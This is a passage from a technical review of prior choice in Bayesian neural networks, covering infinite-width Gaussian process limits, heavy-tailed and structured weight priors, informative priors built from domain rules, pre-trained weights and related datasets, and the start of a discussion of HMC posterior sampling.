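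The variance of the sum is $H$ times that of a single term, so with a fixed $\sigma_v^2$ it grows without limit as the layer widens. Setting $\sigma_v^2 = s^2/H$ cancels this growth. The terms are independent and identically distributed with finite variance, so by the central limit theorem $f(x)$ approaches a Gaussian as $H$ grows.

The same argument covers several inputs at once. A hidden unit's outputs at $x$ and $x'$ are related, because they come from the same weights, so each unit now contributes a vector, and the multivariate central limit theorem makes the values of $f$ at all these inputs jointly Gaussian. A distribution over functions with this property, for every finite set of inputs, is a Gaussian process. Its mean function, here zero, and its covariance function determine it completely:

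$$k(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + s^2\,\mathbb{E}_{u,a}\big[\phi(u^\top x + a)\,\phi(u^\top x' + a)\big].$$

Neal's argument shows that the limit exists but doesn't evaluate this expectation. Williams's *Computing with Infinite Networks* evaluates it for certain nonlinearities and weight priors, so an infinitely wide network can make predictions in time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples.

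For a very wide network, the covariance function describes everything the default prior assumes about functions. With a smooth nonlinearity such as tanh, the functions are smooth, and the correlation between their values at two nearby inputs drops in proportion to the square of the distance between the inputs. If the hidden units are step functions, the correlation drops in proportion to the distance itself, and the functions are as jagged as a Brownian motion path.

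Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved the result for any fixed number of hidden layers, with all of them widening together. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) had argued for it by letting the layers become infinite one after another. In the deep case the covariance function comes from a recursion, one step per layer. For ReLU units without biases, two inputs of equal length whose correlation is $\rho$ at one layer have, at the next, the correlation

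$$\rho' = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)\Big).$$

Two inputs at right angles have a correlation of $\rho = 0$. The correlation is 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two, 0.68 after four and 0.83 after eight. It keeps rising towards 1, where the function has the same value at both inputs. The tanh networks follow a different formula, but a similar drift produces the horizontal lines that Tran and colleagues plotted.

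No real network is infinitely wide, so Matthews and colleagues compared networks with three hidden layers of 50 units, sampled by Monte Carlo, with the matching Gaussian process. The two gave very similar predictions on five of six small data sets. On one of the five, with 100 training points, the network took 44 hours on ten processor cores and the Gaussian process took seconds. They suspect that some published experiments with Bayesian networks would have come out much the same with a Gaussian process. But all six data sets had at most 100 training points and six input variables, and they warn against extrapolating to larger ones. They also found that random networks of a given width are further from the infinite-width limit when they are deeper.

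### What the limit takes away

The sixth data set, on the water resistance of yacht hulls, was the exception: the finite network predicted clearly better than its infinite counterpart. One data set cannot establish why, but the limit does remove something that people value in neural networks. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, a Gaussian process predicts

$$m(x^*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

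where $K$ holds the covariances among the training inputs, $k_*$ holds those between the training inputs and $x^*$, and $y$ holds the labels. The labels appear only at the end, as numbers to average. How similar two inputs count as being depends on $k$, which the prior fixed before any label arrived. A trained network can discover that ears distinguish cats from dogs and then treat pictures with similar ears as alike. The limiting network cannot.

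Because the prior variance of each outgoing weight scales as $1/H$, no single hidden unit has much effect on the output of a wide network. With 10,000 hidden units and $s = 1$, each outgoing weight has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the largest will be about 0.04. Fitting the data therefore does little to turn any one unit into a detector for a useful feature.

Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, list this as the first of three drawbacks of independent Gaussian weights. The second is that a network's outputs become independent of each other as its width goes to infinity. In a finite network, the outputs are uncorrelated but still dependent, because they share hidden units. In the infinite-width limit they are jointly Gaussian, so zero correlation implies independence. A network in that limit that predicts blood pressure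 and heart rate from the same measurements learns nothing about one from labels for the other. The third drawback is that trained weights are neither independent nor Gaussian in practice.

Neal's own remedy was to give the outgoing weights a prior with such heavy tails that its variance is infinite. The ordinary central limit theorem then fails, but a generalisation holds. With Cauchy priors on the weights, the scale must shrink as $1/H$ instead of $1/\sqrt{H}$. At any large width, the expected number of weights above 1 in absolute value is then about 0.64, so a few units keep a large effect however many there are, and the network can still find features. No one has a feasible way to compute with this limit directly, so, as Neal remarked, actual networks might be useful after all.

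A prior with dependent weights can also avoid the single Gaussian process limit. In the model that Apollonio and colleagues study, all the weights leaving a hidden unit share one random variance, so a unit that draws a large variance can strongly affect every output. As the layers widen, the outputs approach a mixture of Gaussian processes and remain dependent on each other. Because the covariance function is random, data can shift probability from one covariance function to another, which a single Gaussian process does not allow. Apollonio and colleagues extended this result to the posterior for Gaussian noise, where the limit is again a mixture.

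### Priors copied from trained networks

If trained weights don't look Gaussian, one could measure them and build a prior from the measurements. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Ober and colleagues, 2021) did this with networks trained in the ordinary way but without weight decay, so that no Gaussian penalty would shape the weights. The networks were a three-layer fully connected network and a three-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, and a ResNet-20, a 20-layer relative of the ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10.

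The weights of both MNIST networks had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them reasonably well. In the ResNet, the weights had heavy tails in the early layers and were close to Gaussian in the later ones. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights, here 3 by 3, that the network slides across the image. Neighbouring weights in a filter tended to have similar values, and in the ResNet this correlation grew stronger in later layers.

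Fortuin and colleagues then sampled posteriors under isotropic Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t priors, and under a Gaussian prior in which two weights of the same filter at distance $d$ have correlation $e^{-d}$, so adjacent weights have a correlation of 0.37 and those in opposite corners 0.06. In fully connected networks, the heavy-tailed priors gave considerably lower test error and NLL than the Gaussian on MNIST and FashionMNIST. With the heavy-tailed priors, calibration was worse on MNIST but better on FashionMNIST, and out-of-distribution detection was about the same on MNIST but worse on FashionMNIST.

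The heavy-tailed priors did not help in convolutional networks, although the measured weights of these networks also had heavy tails. The correlated Gaussian improved on the isotropic one only slightly, except with cold posteriors in the ResNet. No prior was best overall on nine small regression problems, but this is weak evidence because the sampling runs had not converged.

A histogram of trained weights is an unreliable guide to a good prior. One reason may be that pooling weights of different typical sizes produces heavy tails even if each group is Gaussian. For example, an equal mix of Gaussian weights with standard deviations of 1 and 3 has a kurtosis (a measure of tail weight) of 4.9, compared with 3 for any single Gaussian. Fortuin and colleagues similarly attribute the tails to filters having a few large weights in the region they respond to and many near zero around it. An independent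 Laplace prior matches the histogram but doesn't capture this spatial arrangement. Arnstad and colleagues ask whether a prior should imitate the tails that training produces or counteract them.

Their own prior adds structure by giving all the weights that feed a hidden unit a shared variance budget. A Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over ways to divide a whole into shares) splits this budget among the weights, usually unevenly, so most weights shrink towards zero while a few stay large. Networks with 16 hidden units predicted about as well with this prior as with the other priors, and had substantially fewer effective parameters. Its advantages were clearest on moderately small data sets with correlated inputs.

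Theory also supports heavy tails. *Leveraging tails for adaptation* proves, in a simplified regression model and for posteriors that give the data less than full weight, that the estimate approaches the true function at a rate that becomes nearly optimal as the prior's tails get heavier. Heavy tails also suit functions with sudden jumps, such as the edges in an image, but they make optimisation harder because the log density is almost flat far from zero, so its gradient gives an optimiser little information. *Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors* (2026) avoids this by giving each weight its own random variance, so that the prior is Gaussian given the variances. It also describes a second problem, which is that heavy-tailed weights with independent biases crowd the jumps into the centre of the input range. A unit computing $\tanh(wx + b)$ switches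 at $x = -b/w$, so if $w$ is 100 and $b$ is around 1, the switch happens within about 0.01 of zero. The scale of each bias therefore has to increase with the size of its weight.

### Does the architecture make the weight prior unimportant?

Wilson and Izmailov defend the default prior. Like Neal, they hold that a prior over parameters means nothing in isolation, and they conclude that attention should go to the network's structure. A convolutional network treats an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the picture, and its layers build complex patterns out of simple ones. Functions with these properties are probable under almost any vague weight prior, while the network's flexibility keeps other functions possible. *Structured Weight Priors for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) contrasts this view with that of Wenzel and colleagues, who found the predictions of Bayesian networks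 disappointing and called for work on better weight priors.

The measurements by Fortuin and colleagues on ordinary test images fit the defence fairly well. Changing the prior had a considerable effect on fully connected networks, which have no built-in knowledge of images, but little effect on small convolutional ones when the posterior was the one given by Bayes' rule. Even under the default prior, most of their Bayesian networks had better likelihoods and calibration than ordinarily trained networks.

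It fits less well once the inputs change. In the HMC experiments of Izmailov and colleagues, the network that lost so much accuracy on pixelated photographs was convolutional, and its architecture did not make up for the isotropic prior.

The weight prior can also change what the architecture contributes. Fortuin and colleagues cite work by Novak and others showing that, in convolutional networks with infinitely many filters and an isotropic prior, using the same filter across the whole image has no effect. These networks therefore lose much of the advantage that convolution gives on images. Garriga-Alonso and van der Wilk later showed that spatially correlated weights avoid this loss and improve performance. In networks of ordinary width, the correlated prior brought the smaller gains already described, so the default prior hurts performance far less there than the infinite-filter limit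 suggests.

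## How can knowledge of a problem be written into a prior?

Replacing a Gaussian prior with another simple distribution changes little by itself. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained convolutional image classifiers with Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy priors, using several approximations to the posterior. The prior had little effect on accuracy or calibration, and the approximation mattered much more. They fixed the scale of each prior instead of tuning it, so better settings may exist. Still, the result isn't surprising, because none of these distributions contains any information about the images.

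An informative prior contains knowledge of the problem, for example that most of the inputs are irrelevant or that a pendulum with friction can't gain energy. This knowledge is hard to write into a prior because it is about functions, while the prior is a distribution over weights. Researchers have got around this by setting the scale of the weights from known properties of the data, turning a rule into a loss, reusing the weights from an earlier task, stating the prior over functions directly, or learning the prior from related datasets.

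### Few relevant inputs and a weak signal

Someone predicting a blood measurement from genetic variants knows in advance that most variants are irrelevant and that the relevant ones explain only a small part of the differences between people. In *Informative Bayesian Neural Network Priors for Weak Signals*, Cui, Havulinna and colleagues (2021) write both facts into the prior.

To express the first fact, they give each input a switch. When the switch is off, every weight leaving that input is zero and the network ignores the input. The standard version, called the spike-and-slab prior, turns on each switch independently with the same probability. With 400 inputs and a probability of 5%, the number of active inputs is about 20 and nearly always between 10 and 30. Few scientists can be so precise. Cui and colleagues instead let the user choose any distribution $p_m$ over the number $m$ of active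 inputs, and split the probability of each $m$ equally among all the ways of choosing $m$ inputs out of $D$:

$$p(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_D) = p_m(m) \Big/ \binom{D}{m}, \qquad m = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \tau_i,$$

where $\tau_i$ is 1 if input $i$ is active and 0 if not.

A prior on the number of inputs makes the switches depend on each other. Suppose the user thinks any number of inputs from 0 to 30 is equally likely, and each input beyond 30 makes the total about twelve times less probable. Under the spike-and-slab prior, the odds of switching on one more input are always 1 to 19. Under the new prior, they are about 1 to 12 for the thirtieth input and 1 to 145 for the thirty-first, so once the model has found the real inputs, it needs much stronger evidence to include false ones. Cui and colleagues tested this in a linear model with 20 real signals among 400 candidates. The new prior was no better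 than the spike-and-slab at low noise, but clearly better when the noise was high and the signals strong.

The second fact concerns the share of the label's variance that the network can explain:

$$\text{PVE}(w) = \frac{\text{Var}(f_w(x))}{\text{Var}(f_w(x)) + \sigma^2}.$$

If the noise variance is 1 and a network's output varies across the inputs with variance 16, the network accounts for 16/17, or 94%, of the total variance. Halving every weight in a network with two layers of weights, ReLU units and no biases shrinks the output to a quarter and its variance to 1, so the share drops to 50%. The scale of the weights under the prior therefore determines the expected strength of the signal. The user states a belief about the share as a distribution between 0 and 1, and an optimiser adjusts the scale parameters until the shares of networks simulated from the prior match that distribution.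 This step uses the inputs but no labels.

Cui and colleagues added 100 irrelevant inputs to each of seven public regression datasets, and enough noise that at most 20% of the variance was explainable. On the scale they used, always predicting the average gives a mean squared error of about 1. A Gaussian prior whose scales had vague priors of their own gave an error of 0.850 on bike rentals and 0.989 on yacht hulls. A prior that encoded both the sparsity and the explainable variance lowered these errors to 0.827 and 0.886, and was the most accurate on four of the seven datasets. The gain was small where data were plentiful. On California house prices, with 20,000 examples, the error fell only from 0.866 to 0.861. On the original datasets, where there was no knowledge of sparsity to add, the sparsity prior didn't help.

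Their test on the daily traffic of Wikipedia articles is more surprising because the prior contained almost no knowledge of the problem. It only made every value of the share of variance explained by the network equally likely. This made no difference for forecasts 7 days ahead, but at 28 days the network explained 10.9% of the variance, against 6.6% with vague priors on the weights' scales. The vague priors had put nearly all their probability on the network explaining close to 100% of the variance, a much stronger assumption than intended.

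The genetic experiment used data on 4,620 people to predict six blood measurements, each from the variants in one gene. The prior combined the assumption that fewer than 20% of a gene's variants mattered with the likely signal strength from earlier studies. Knowledge of the signal strength improved accuracy in all six cases. Without it, a Gaussian prior with a cross-validated scale could overfit so badly that always predicting the average was better. For two of the genes, though, a linear regression did about as well as the best network. Signal strength was measured as the share of variance explained, which is defined only for regression, so classification would need another measure.

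### Rules turned into a loss

Some knowledge is about how a network should behave. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors* (Sam, Pukdee and colleagues, 2024) covers any rule that can be written as a loss $\phi(w, x) \geq 0$, which needs no labels and is zero when the network with weights $w$ obeys the rule at input $x$. In one example, a network predicts the next state of a double pendulum with friction, and $\phi$ is the energy that the predicted state has gained, or zero if it has lost energy. In another, a classifier should ignore an image's background, and $\phi$ is the squared norm of the gradient of the output with respect to the background pixels.

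They then apply Bayes' rule before any labels arrive. They treat the rule as a measurement, as if someone had observed $\phi = 0$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\tau$ at each of $k$ unlabelled inputs:

$$p(w \mid X', \phi) \;\propto\; p(w) \prod_{i=1}^{k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\phi(w, x_i')^2}{2\tau^2}\right),$$

where $p(w)$ is the isotropic Gaussian prior. A network that breaks the rule by exactly $\tau$ at each of 100 inputs becomes $e^{50}$ times less probable relative to one that obeys it. The strictness thus depends on the number of unlabelled inputs as well as on $\tau$.

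This distribution has no convenient formula, so Sam and colleagues fit a Gaussian to it by variational inference. Its covariance matrix is $\sum_{j=1}^{r} v_j v_j^\top + \sigma^2 I$, with a small fixed $\sigma$ and between 10 and 30 learned directions $v_j$. The weights can vary widely along those directions but only slightly along all others. This Gaussian becomes the prior for ordinary posterior sampling on the labelled data. The directions matter, because replacing this prior with a Gaussian with independent weights reduced accuracy on an image task from 78.2% to 76.5%, about the same as under the default prior.

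That task, DecoyMNIST, adds a patch to the background of handwritten digits. The patch is paired with different digits in training than at test time, so a network that relies on it fails. The second task is to predict from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, whether a patient in intensive care receives drugs to raise blood pressure. Under its rules, doctors should intervene for patients with certain combinations of blood and urine results. The score for this task is the AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen patient who received the treatment above a randomly chosen one who didn't. "Violation" is the average of $\phi$, and lower is better.

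| Method | DecoyMNIST accuracy (%) | Violation | MIMIC-IV AUROC | Violation | Pendulum error | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian prior | 76.4 | 1.06 | 0.6981 | 0.1624 | 0.0036 | 0.0319 |
| Gaussian prior, variance tuned on the evidence | 76.5 | 1.14 | 0.6980 | 0.1625 | 0.0043 | 0.0367 |
| Prior matched to a Gaussian process | 75.5 | 1.54 | 0.6979 | 0.1628 | – | – |
| Prior learned from the rule | 78.2 | 0.44 | 0.6983 | 0.1619 | 0.0041 | 0.0025 |
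| Ensemble trained with the rule as a penalty | 81.8 | 0.14 | 0.6982 | 0.1623 | 0.0003 | 0.0043 |

The rule brought a real gain on DecoyMNIST. On MIMIC-IV, it raised AUROC by only 0.0002, less than the standard error of the default prior's score. On the pendulum, the predictions violated energy conservation about 13 times less but were slightly less accurate, by an amount within the margin of error. Sam and colleagues explain that 18,000 labelled examples had already taught the network enough about the pendulum.

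The ensemble in the last row, which averages several networks trained with $\phi$ added to the loss, was more accurate than the Bayesian version on DecoyMNIST and no worse on MIMIC-IV. Its pendulum error is hard to believe, since a single network trained with the penalty had an error of 0.186, almost 600 times larger. Sam and colleagues argue that the prior takes less computation, because one has to evaluate the rule only while learning the prior and can then draw any number of posterior samples. That matters if the rule is slow to evaluate and the number of samples is large, but here they averaged only three to five.

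On MIMIC-IV, training removed most of the learned prior's advantage in following the rule. Before training, networks drawn from the learned prior had an average violation of 0.0006, against 0.287 for the isotropic prior. After training on 2,000 labelled examples, both were at about 0.162. This may be partly because Sam and colleagues tuned a factor that controls how much weight the prior gets relative to the labels.

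### Constraints on the output

Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2020) had earlier built a narrower version of this idea in *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks*. The user specifies a region of inputs and which outputs are allowed or forbidden there. At the start of inference, the method draws a finite set of inputs from the region and multiplies the isotropic Gaussian prior by a score for how well the network's outputs at those inputs satisfy the constraint. For a classifier, the score is a Dirichlet density that favours high probabilities for the allowed classes. The result is still a density over weights, so any inference method can use it.

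In their medical task, which was similar to the one above, the network should recommend treatment for low blood pressure if a patient in intensive care has either high lactate and low bicarbonate, or high creatinine, high blood urea nitrogen and low urine output. The network broke these rules at 78% of the inputs sampled from the region where they apply under the default prior, and at 14% under the constrained prior. Yang and colleagues describe predictive performance as unchanged, but accuracy on the test set fell from 73.8% to 70.6%, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the patients who need treatment, rose from 0.222 to 0.290.

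Sam and colleagues applied the same rules to MIMIC-IV and saw almost no benefit. The most likely reason for the difference is that Yang and colleagues deliberately placed the constraints in regions that their training data did not cover. Only the prior can inform the network there, as with the inputs that never varied in training. Where labelled patients do cover the region, the network has already learned most of the rule from their data, or the data have contradicted it.

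### Soft priors, hard constraints and wrong rules

Yang and colleagues count a constraint as satisfied to within $\epsilon$ if the permitted outputs have a probability of at least $1 - \epsilon$ under the network's forecasts at every input in the region. A hard constraint has $\epsilon = 0$. Their prior, like that of Sam and colleagues, is soft, which means it makes violations unlikely but still possible.

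The one-weight model shows what this changes when the rule is wrong. Suppose an expert says that the weight is at most 0.5 when it is really 2. A hard constraint is the cut-off prior from the earlier example, which rules out the true value permanently. A soft one could multiply the prior density above 0.5 by $e^{-(w-0.5)^2/(2 \cdot 0.1^2)}$. Before any data arrive, the two are nearly the same, since the soft version leaves only about 6% of the probability above 0.5. The data then separate them:

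| Constraint "the weight is at most 0.5" | Posterior mean, 100 observations averaging 2 | Posterior mean, 10,000 observations averaging 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.49 | 0.4999 |
| Soft, scale 0.1 | 1.24 | 1.98 |

The data eventually outweigh the soft rule, but after 100 observations the result is 1.24, the kind of compromise that Gagnon criticised. With the mixture prior described earlier, the data would override the rule much sooner.

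Data can correct a wrong rule only where they contradict it. Rules help most in regions without training examples, where nobody can detect the errors a wrong rule causes by looking at the fit. Yang and colleagues warn that an expert could misspecify a constraint, even maliciously, and recommend publishing constraints so that others can review them.

A constraint can also counteract flaws in the training data. Yang and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the labels of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to rate how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found the tool to be biased against African Americans. The ordinary Bayesian network rated 35.5% of African American defendants and 10.8% of the others as high-risk. Adding a constraint that tied the rating to whether each person had actually reoffended within two years changed these shares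 to 33.5% and 30.6%. Because the constraint was meant to override the COMPAS labels, agreement with them necessarily fell, from 83.7% to 70.8%. The gap between the groups narrowed almost entirely because the network rated more of the other defendants as high-risk, which is perhaps not what most people want from a fairer tool.

It is hard to build a strict guarantee into the prior, because cutting the density off at a boundary makes gradient-based inference unstable. Yang and colleagues suggest sampling under the soft prior and then discarding every network that violates the constraint. In a small regression example, this would have discarded all 100 networks sampled under the default prior, but only 4% of those sampled under a soft prior based on checking the constraint at five inputs. The guarantee still covers only the inputs at which the surviving networks are checked, and these are a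 tiny part of the region when there are many input variables.

### Asking for doubt about unfamiliar patients

A user may know only that the network should be unsure about cases unlike those in its training data. In *Informative Priors Improve the Reliability of Multimodal Clinical Data Classification*, Lechuga Lopez, Rudner and Shamout (2023) built this knowledge into a prior for a network that uses chest X-rays and time series from intensive care records to predict which of 25 conditions a patient has. To create unfamiliar cases, they blurred, cropped, flipped or inverted the training X-rays, and reversed the training time series, added noise to them or removed their beginnings. Their prior gives high probability to weights whose predictions on these cases are uncertain. They then fitted a mean-field Gaussian posterior using 7,756 patient stays and tested it on 2,161 others.

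The AUPRC in the results is the area under the precision-recall curve, a score that emphasises finding the positive cases. In the selective versions, the model passes its most uncertain cases to a clinician and is scored on the rest. The reported value is the average of these scores as the share of cases passed on goes from 0% to 99%.

| Model | AUROC | AUPRC | Selective AUROC | Selective AUPRC |
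|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.726 | 0.503 | 0.724 | 0.439 |
| Bayesian, standard Gaussian prior | 0.729 | 0.507 | 0.748 | 0.448 |
| Bayesian, informative prior | 0.735 | 0.514 | 0.748 | 0.452 |

The informative prior was meant to improve the model's uncertainty estimates, but both Bayesian networks have the same selective AUROC, so all of the improvement in that measure came from switching from an ordinary network to a Bayesian one. The informative prior did have the best AUROC, but its 95% confidence interval (0.728 to 0.742) overlaps that of the standard prior (0.722 to 0.736). Because both models were tested on the same patients, the overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, but any difference would be small.

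In every row, the selective AUPRC is lower than the ordinary one, so handing over the most uncertain cases made the score worse. Lechuga Lopez and colleagues note that poor calibration can cause this. It could also be that the model was most uncertain about patients who did have a condition, and removing them lowers the AUPRC regardless of calibration. Either way, the paper's title is stronger than these results justify.

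### Pre-trained weights as a prior

Most people who train an image classifier today start from a network pre-trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet, then continue training on their own smaller dataset. This is strange in Bayesian terms, because the pre-trained weights $\mu$ serve only as a starting point, while weight decay still corresponds to a prior centred on zero, which pulls the weights away from $\mu$. A prior centred on $\mu$ would instead pull the weights towards $\mu$.

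In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) also took the shape of the prior from the earlier task. They continued training the ImageNet network for a few epochs and recorded its weights along the way. The average of these weights gives the mean of a Gaussian, and their spread gives its covariance $\Sigma$, which combines a separate variance for each weight with a few directions along which many weights vary together. This Gaussian approximates the posterior of the earlier task. Using it as the prior for the next task is sequential updating, which Bayes' rule permits as long as the labels that shaped the prior aren't reused in the likelihood.

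Sequential updating assumes that both datasets come from the same distribution. ImageNet is so large that its posterior is very narrow, but the weights it favors may not be best for another task. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore multiply the covariance by a factor $\lambda \geq 1$, which they choose on held-out data from the new task. Accuracy dropped sharply when $\lambda$ was too small, because the prior strongly favored weights that didn't suit the new task, whereas too large a $\lambda$ made the prior nearly flat and only lost the benefit of the extra knowledge. When the source is unfamiliar, a prior that is too wide is therefore safer than one that is too narrow.

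With 1,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, their learned prior with MAP estimation reached an accuracy of 73%, against 64% for standard fine-tuning, and averaging over the posterior raised it further. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, set out to extend these gains to medical images and found that the original comparison was unfair to standard fine-tuning. When they tuned every method separately, standard fine-tuning reached 78% to 82% in the same setting, better than the accuracy originally reported for the learned prior. They also found two faults in the released code, which scaled part of the covariance by $\lambda^2$ instead of $\lambda$ and applied weight decay towards zero on top of the learned prior.

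Harvey and colleagues compared three priors on the pre-trained layers. Training started from the pre-trained weights each time.

| Method | Prior on the weights | Knowledge it takes from the earlier task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | $\mathcal{N}(0, \lambda I)$ | None, apart from the starting point |
| Centred prior | $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \lambda I)$ | The best weights |
| Centred and shaped prior | $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \lambda \Sigma)$ | The best weights and the directions in which they can vary |

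With 5 to 300 labelled images per class, the informative priors failed to improve results or worsened them on two of five datasets, improved them by 1.5 to 3 percentage points on two others, and improved them by more than 8 points on the fifth. The centred prior did about as well as the shaped one, although Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had found the shape important. Harvey and colleagues tested only MAP estimates, so they didn't test the earlier claim that averaging over the posterior helps more when the prior is informative.

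The success of the simple centred prior helps people who download pre-trained networks, since publishers rarely supply a covariance matrix. *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials* (2025) applies a Bayesian approach to large pre-trained models of the forces between atoms, which researchers adapt to a particular material using one to a few hundred examples. It rejects the method of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues as impractical for these models, because someone would have to construct the prior during pre-training. It also describes the use of priors to carry over existing knowledge as "very underutilized in the literature".

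*A Three-Stage Bayesian Transfer Learning Framework to Improve Predictions in Data-Scarce Domains* (2025) centres each weight's prior on its pre-trained value, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and then trains on the new data alone. In the one-weight model, a prior that narrow counted as much as 100 observations. Using the same width for all weights is crude, because 0.1 is a large change to a weight of 0.02 and a small one to a weight of 3.

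### Priors over functions

A Gaussian process lets people state their expectations about a function directly, for example that it is smooth or repeats every 24 hours. One can choose a Gaussian process and then look for a weight prior that produces similar functions. Tran and colleagues drew functions from the network and from the Gaussian process and compared their values at a set of inputs. They then adjusted the parameters of the weight prior to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of values, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The resulting prior can be used with ordinary posterior sampling, and they reported large improvements over the default prior. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) extends the approach by learning the network's activation functions along with the weight prior. This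 makes a close match possible for wide networks with few layers, whereas earlier methods often needed deep ones.

Skipping the weight prior and comparing the approximate posterior directly with the Gaussian process usually fails in variational inference, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions over functions is infinite for most Gaussian processes of interest. For example, all functions of the one-weight network $f_w(x) = wx$ satisfy $f(2) = 2f(1)$. Under a typical Gaussian process, the pair of values $f(1)$ and $f(2)$ can fall anywhere in the plane, so the probability that it falls exactly on that line is zero. The approximation therefore puts all its probability on a set of functions that has zero probability under the prior, and the divergence is infinite whatever the distribution of $w$. The same happens with a larger network, because its outputs at more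 inputs than it has weights lie on a lower-dimensional surface within the space of all possible outputs.

Adding a little noise to the outputs makes the divergence finite, but then its value depends on the noise. In the one-weight example with two inputs, each tenfold reduction in the noise's standard deviation adds about 2.3 to the divergence, without limit. Methods that compute the divergence at a small set of inputs get a finite value only because they use too few inputs.

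Cinquin and Bamler (2025) replace the divergence with a regularised one, which stays finite because it in effect adds noise of a fixed size to both distributions. The user must also choose the size of this noise. FSP-Laplace (Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) avoids the divergence altogether. It trains a single network, replacing weight decay with a penalty that measures how improbable the network's function is under the Gaussian process. It then linearises the network to fit a Gaussian around the result.

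Smoothness is often the wrong kind of knowledge to put in a prior. In the comparison by Sam and colleagues, a prior matched to a Gaussian process did slightly worse than the isotropic one on DecoyMNIST, because assuming smoothness doesn't make a network ignore the patch. Cui and colleagues tested a function-space prior with a Gaussian process. On concrete-strength data, it equalled their best result, with an error of 0.124. On bike rentals, its error was 0.169, while the best network's was 0.065. When they added 100 irrelevant inputs, its error rose to about 1 on all seven datasets, no better than predicting the average. They suggest that a covariance function with a separate scale for each input might fix this.

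Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) raise a broader objection in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*. They argue that a Gaussian process prior turns Bayesian deep learning into approximate Gaussian process inference, and so brings back the loss of learned features described in the previous section.

### Priors learned from related datasets

Rochussen and Fortuin propose learning the weight prior from many datasets that resemble the one at hand. To compute a posterior for each dataset quickly, they treat each layer as a linear regression. A small auxiliary network maps each training example to a made-up target and a noise level for every unit in the layer. Given these targets and the outputs of the layer below, the posterior over the layer's weights is exactly Gaussian and follows from adding precisions, as in the linear model. The method samples the layer's weights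 from this Gaussian, computes the layer's outputs and moves up to the next layer.

Training adjusts the auxiliary networks and the prior together, over all the datasets. The objective rewards good predictions on held-out points and accurate approximate posteriors. The prior on the weights entering each unit is still Gaussian, but its mean and covariance matrix are learned.

After training on sawtooth functions, step functions or artificial heart traces, the learned prior generated new functions that looked almost the same as the real ones. This matters to the dispute over the shape of the prior because a Gaussian prior over weights can describe functions with sudden jumps if it has suitable means and correlations. The default prior's zero means, equal variances and independence limit it more than its bell shape does.

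Rochussen and Fortuin then asked whether a good prior makes the choice of approximation unimportant. They compared six methods, including HMC or a version of it that uses random subsets of the data, mean-field variational inference, and their own. They ran each method with a standard prior and with a learned one, on 16 test datasets from each of four sources. Three sources were artificial, and the fourth was rainfall over part of Europe, which the network had to predict from longitude, latitude and temperature. In the rainfall tests they withheld all observations from Switzerland, in the middle of the map, so that predictions there depended heavily on the prior. Their method correctly reported greater uncertainty inside Switzerland than outside it.

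The learned prior almost always improved the predictions, in both error and log predictive density. But the methods still differed considerably under it, and Rochussen and Fortuin conclude that a good prior doesn't remove the need for accurate inference. They trained the prior jointly with their own approximation, which may favour that approximation in the comparison but doesn't explain the differences among the other five methods.

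A learned prior can also overfit when it is learned from few datasets. Rochussen and Fortuin tried to predict the age of infant abalones, a kind of shellfish, after learning a prior from only two datasets, one of males and one of females. Learning the whole prior clearly led to overfitting. The best results came from learning 80% of it and leaving the rest, in the later layers, at the default. In a second test, on gene activity in ten groups of cells, learning half of the prior worked best. The method also becomes computationally demanding as layers get wider, and it needs several related datasets. Rochussen and Fortuin consider finding a good prior for a single dataset an unsolved problem.

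## What does the exact posterior look like?

Nobody can write down the weight posterior of a deep network, but with enough computing power one can draw samples from something close to it. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) did this for image and text classifiers in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, and their results are still the usual reference point. Their samples came from a large connected region containing many different functions, unlike the single Gaussian bump that most approximations assume. Some of this complexity doesn't affect predictions, because many weight settings compute the same function, but the rest does.

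### Sampling without shortcuts

HMC treats a weight setting as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape in which probable settings lie low. Each round gives the particle a random push and follows its path in small steps, computing the gradient of the log posterior on the whole training set at every step. An accept-or-reject test then corrects for the error from taking finite steps. If the end of the path passes, it becomes the next sample; otherwise, the particle returns to where it started the round. Given unlimited time, the samples follow the posterior exactly. Some samplers use less computation by calculating the gradient on a small random batch of examples and skipping the test, but both shortcuts distort the sampled distribution.

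The main experiment used a ResNet-20 with about 270,000 weights and 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues replaced batch normalisation, a standard layer that makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch. They also left out data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images. Both techniques make it unclear what the likelihood is.

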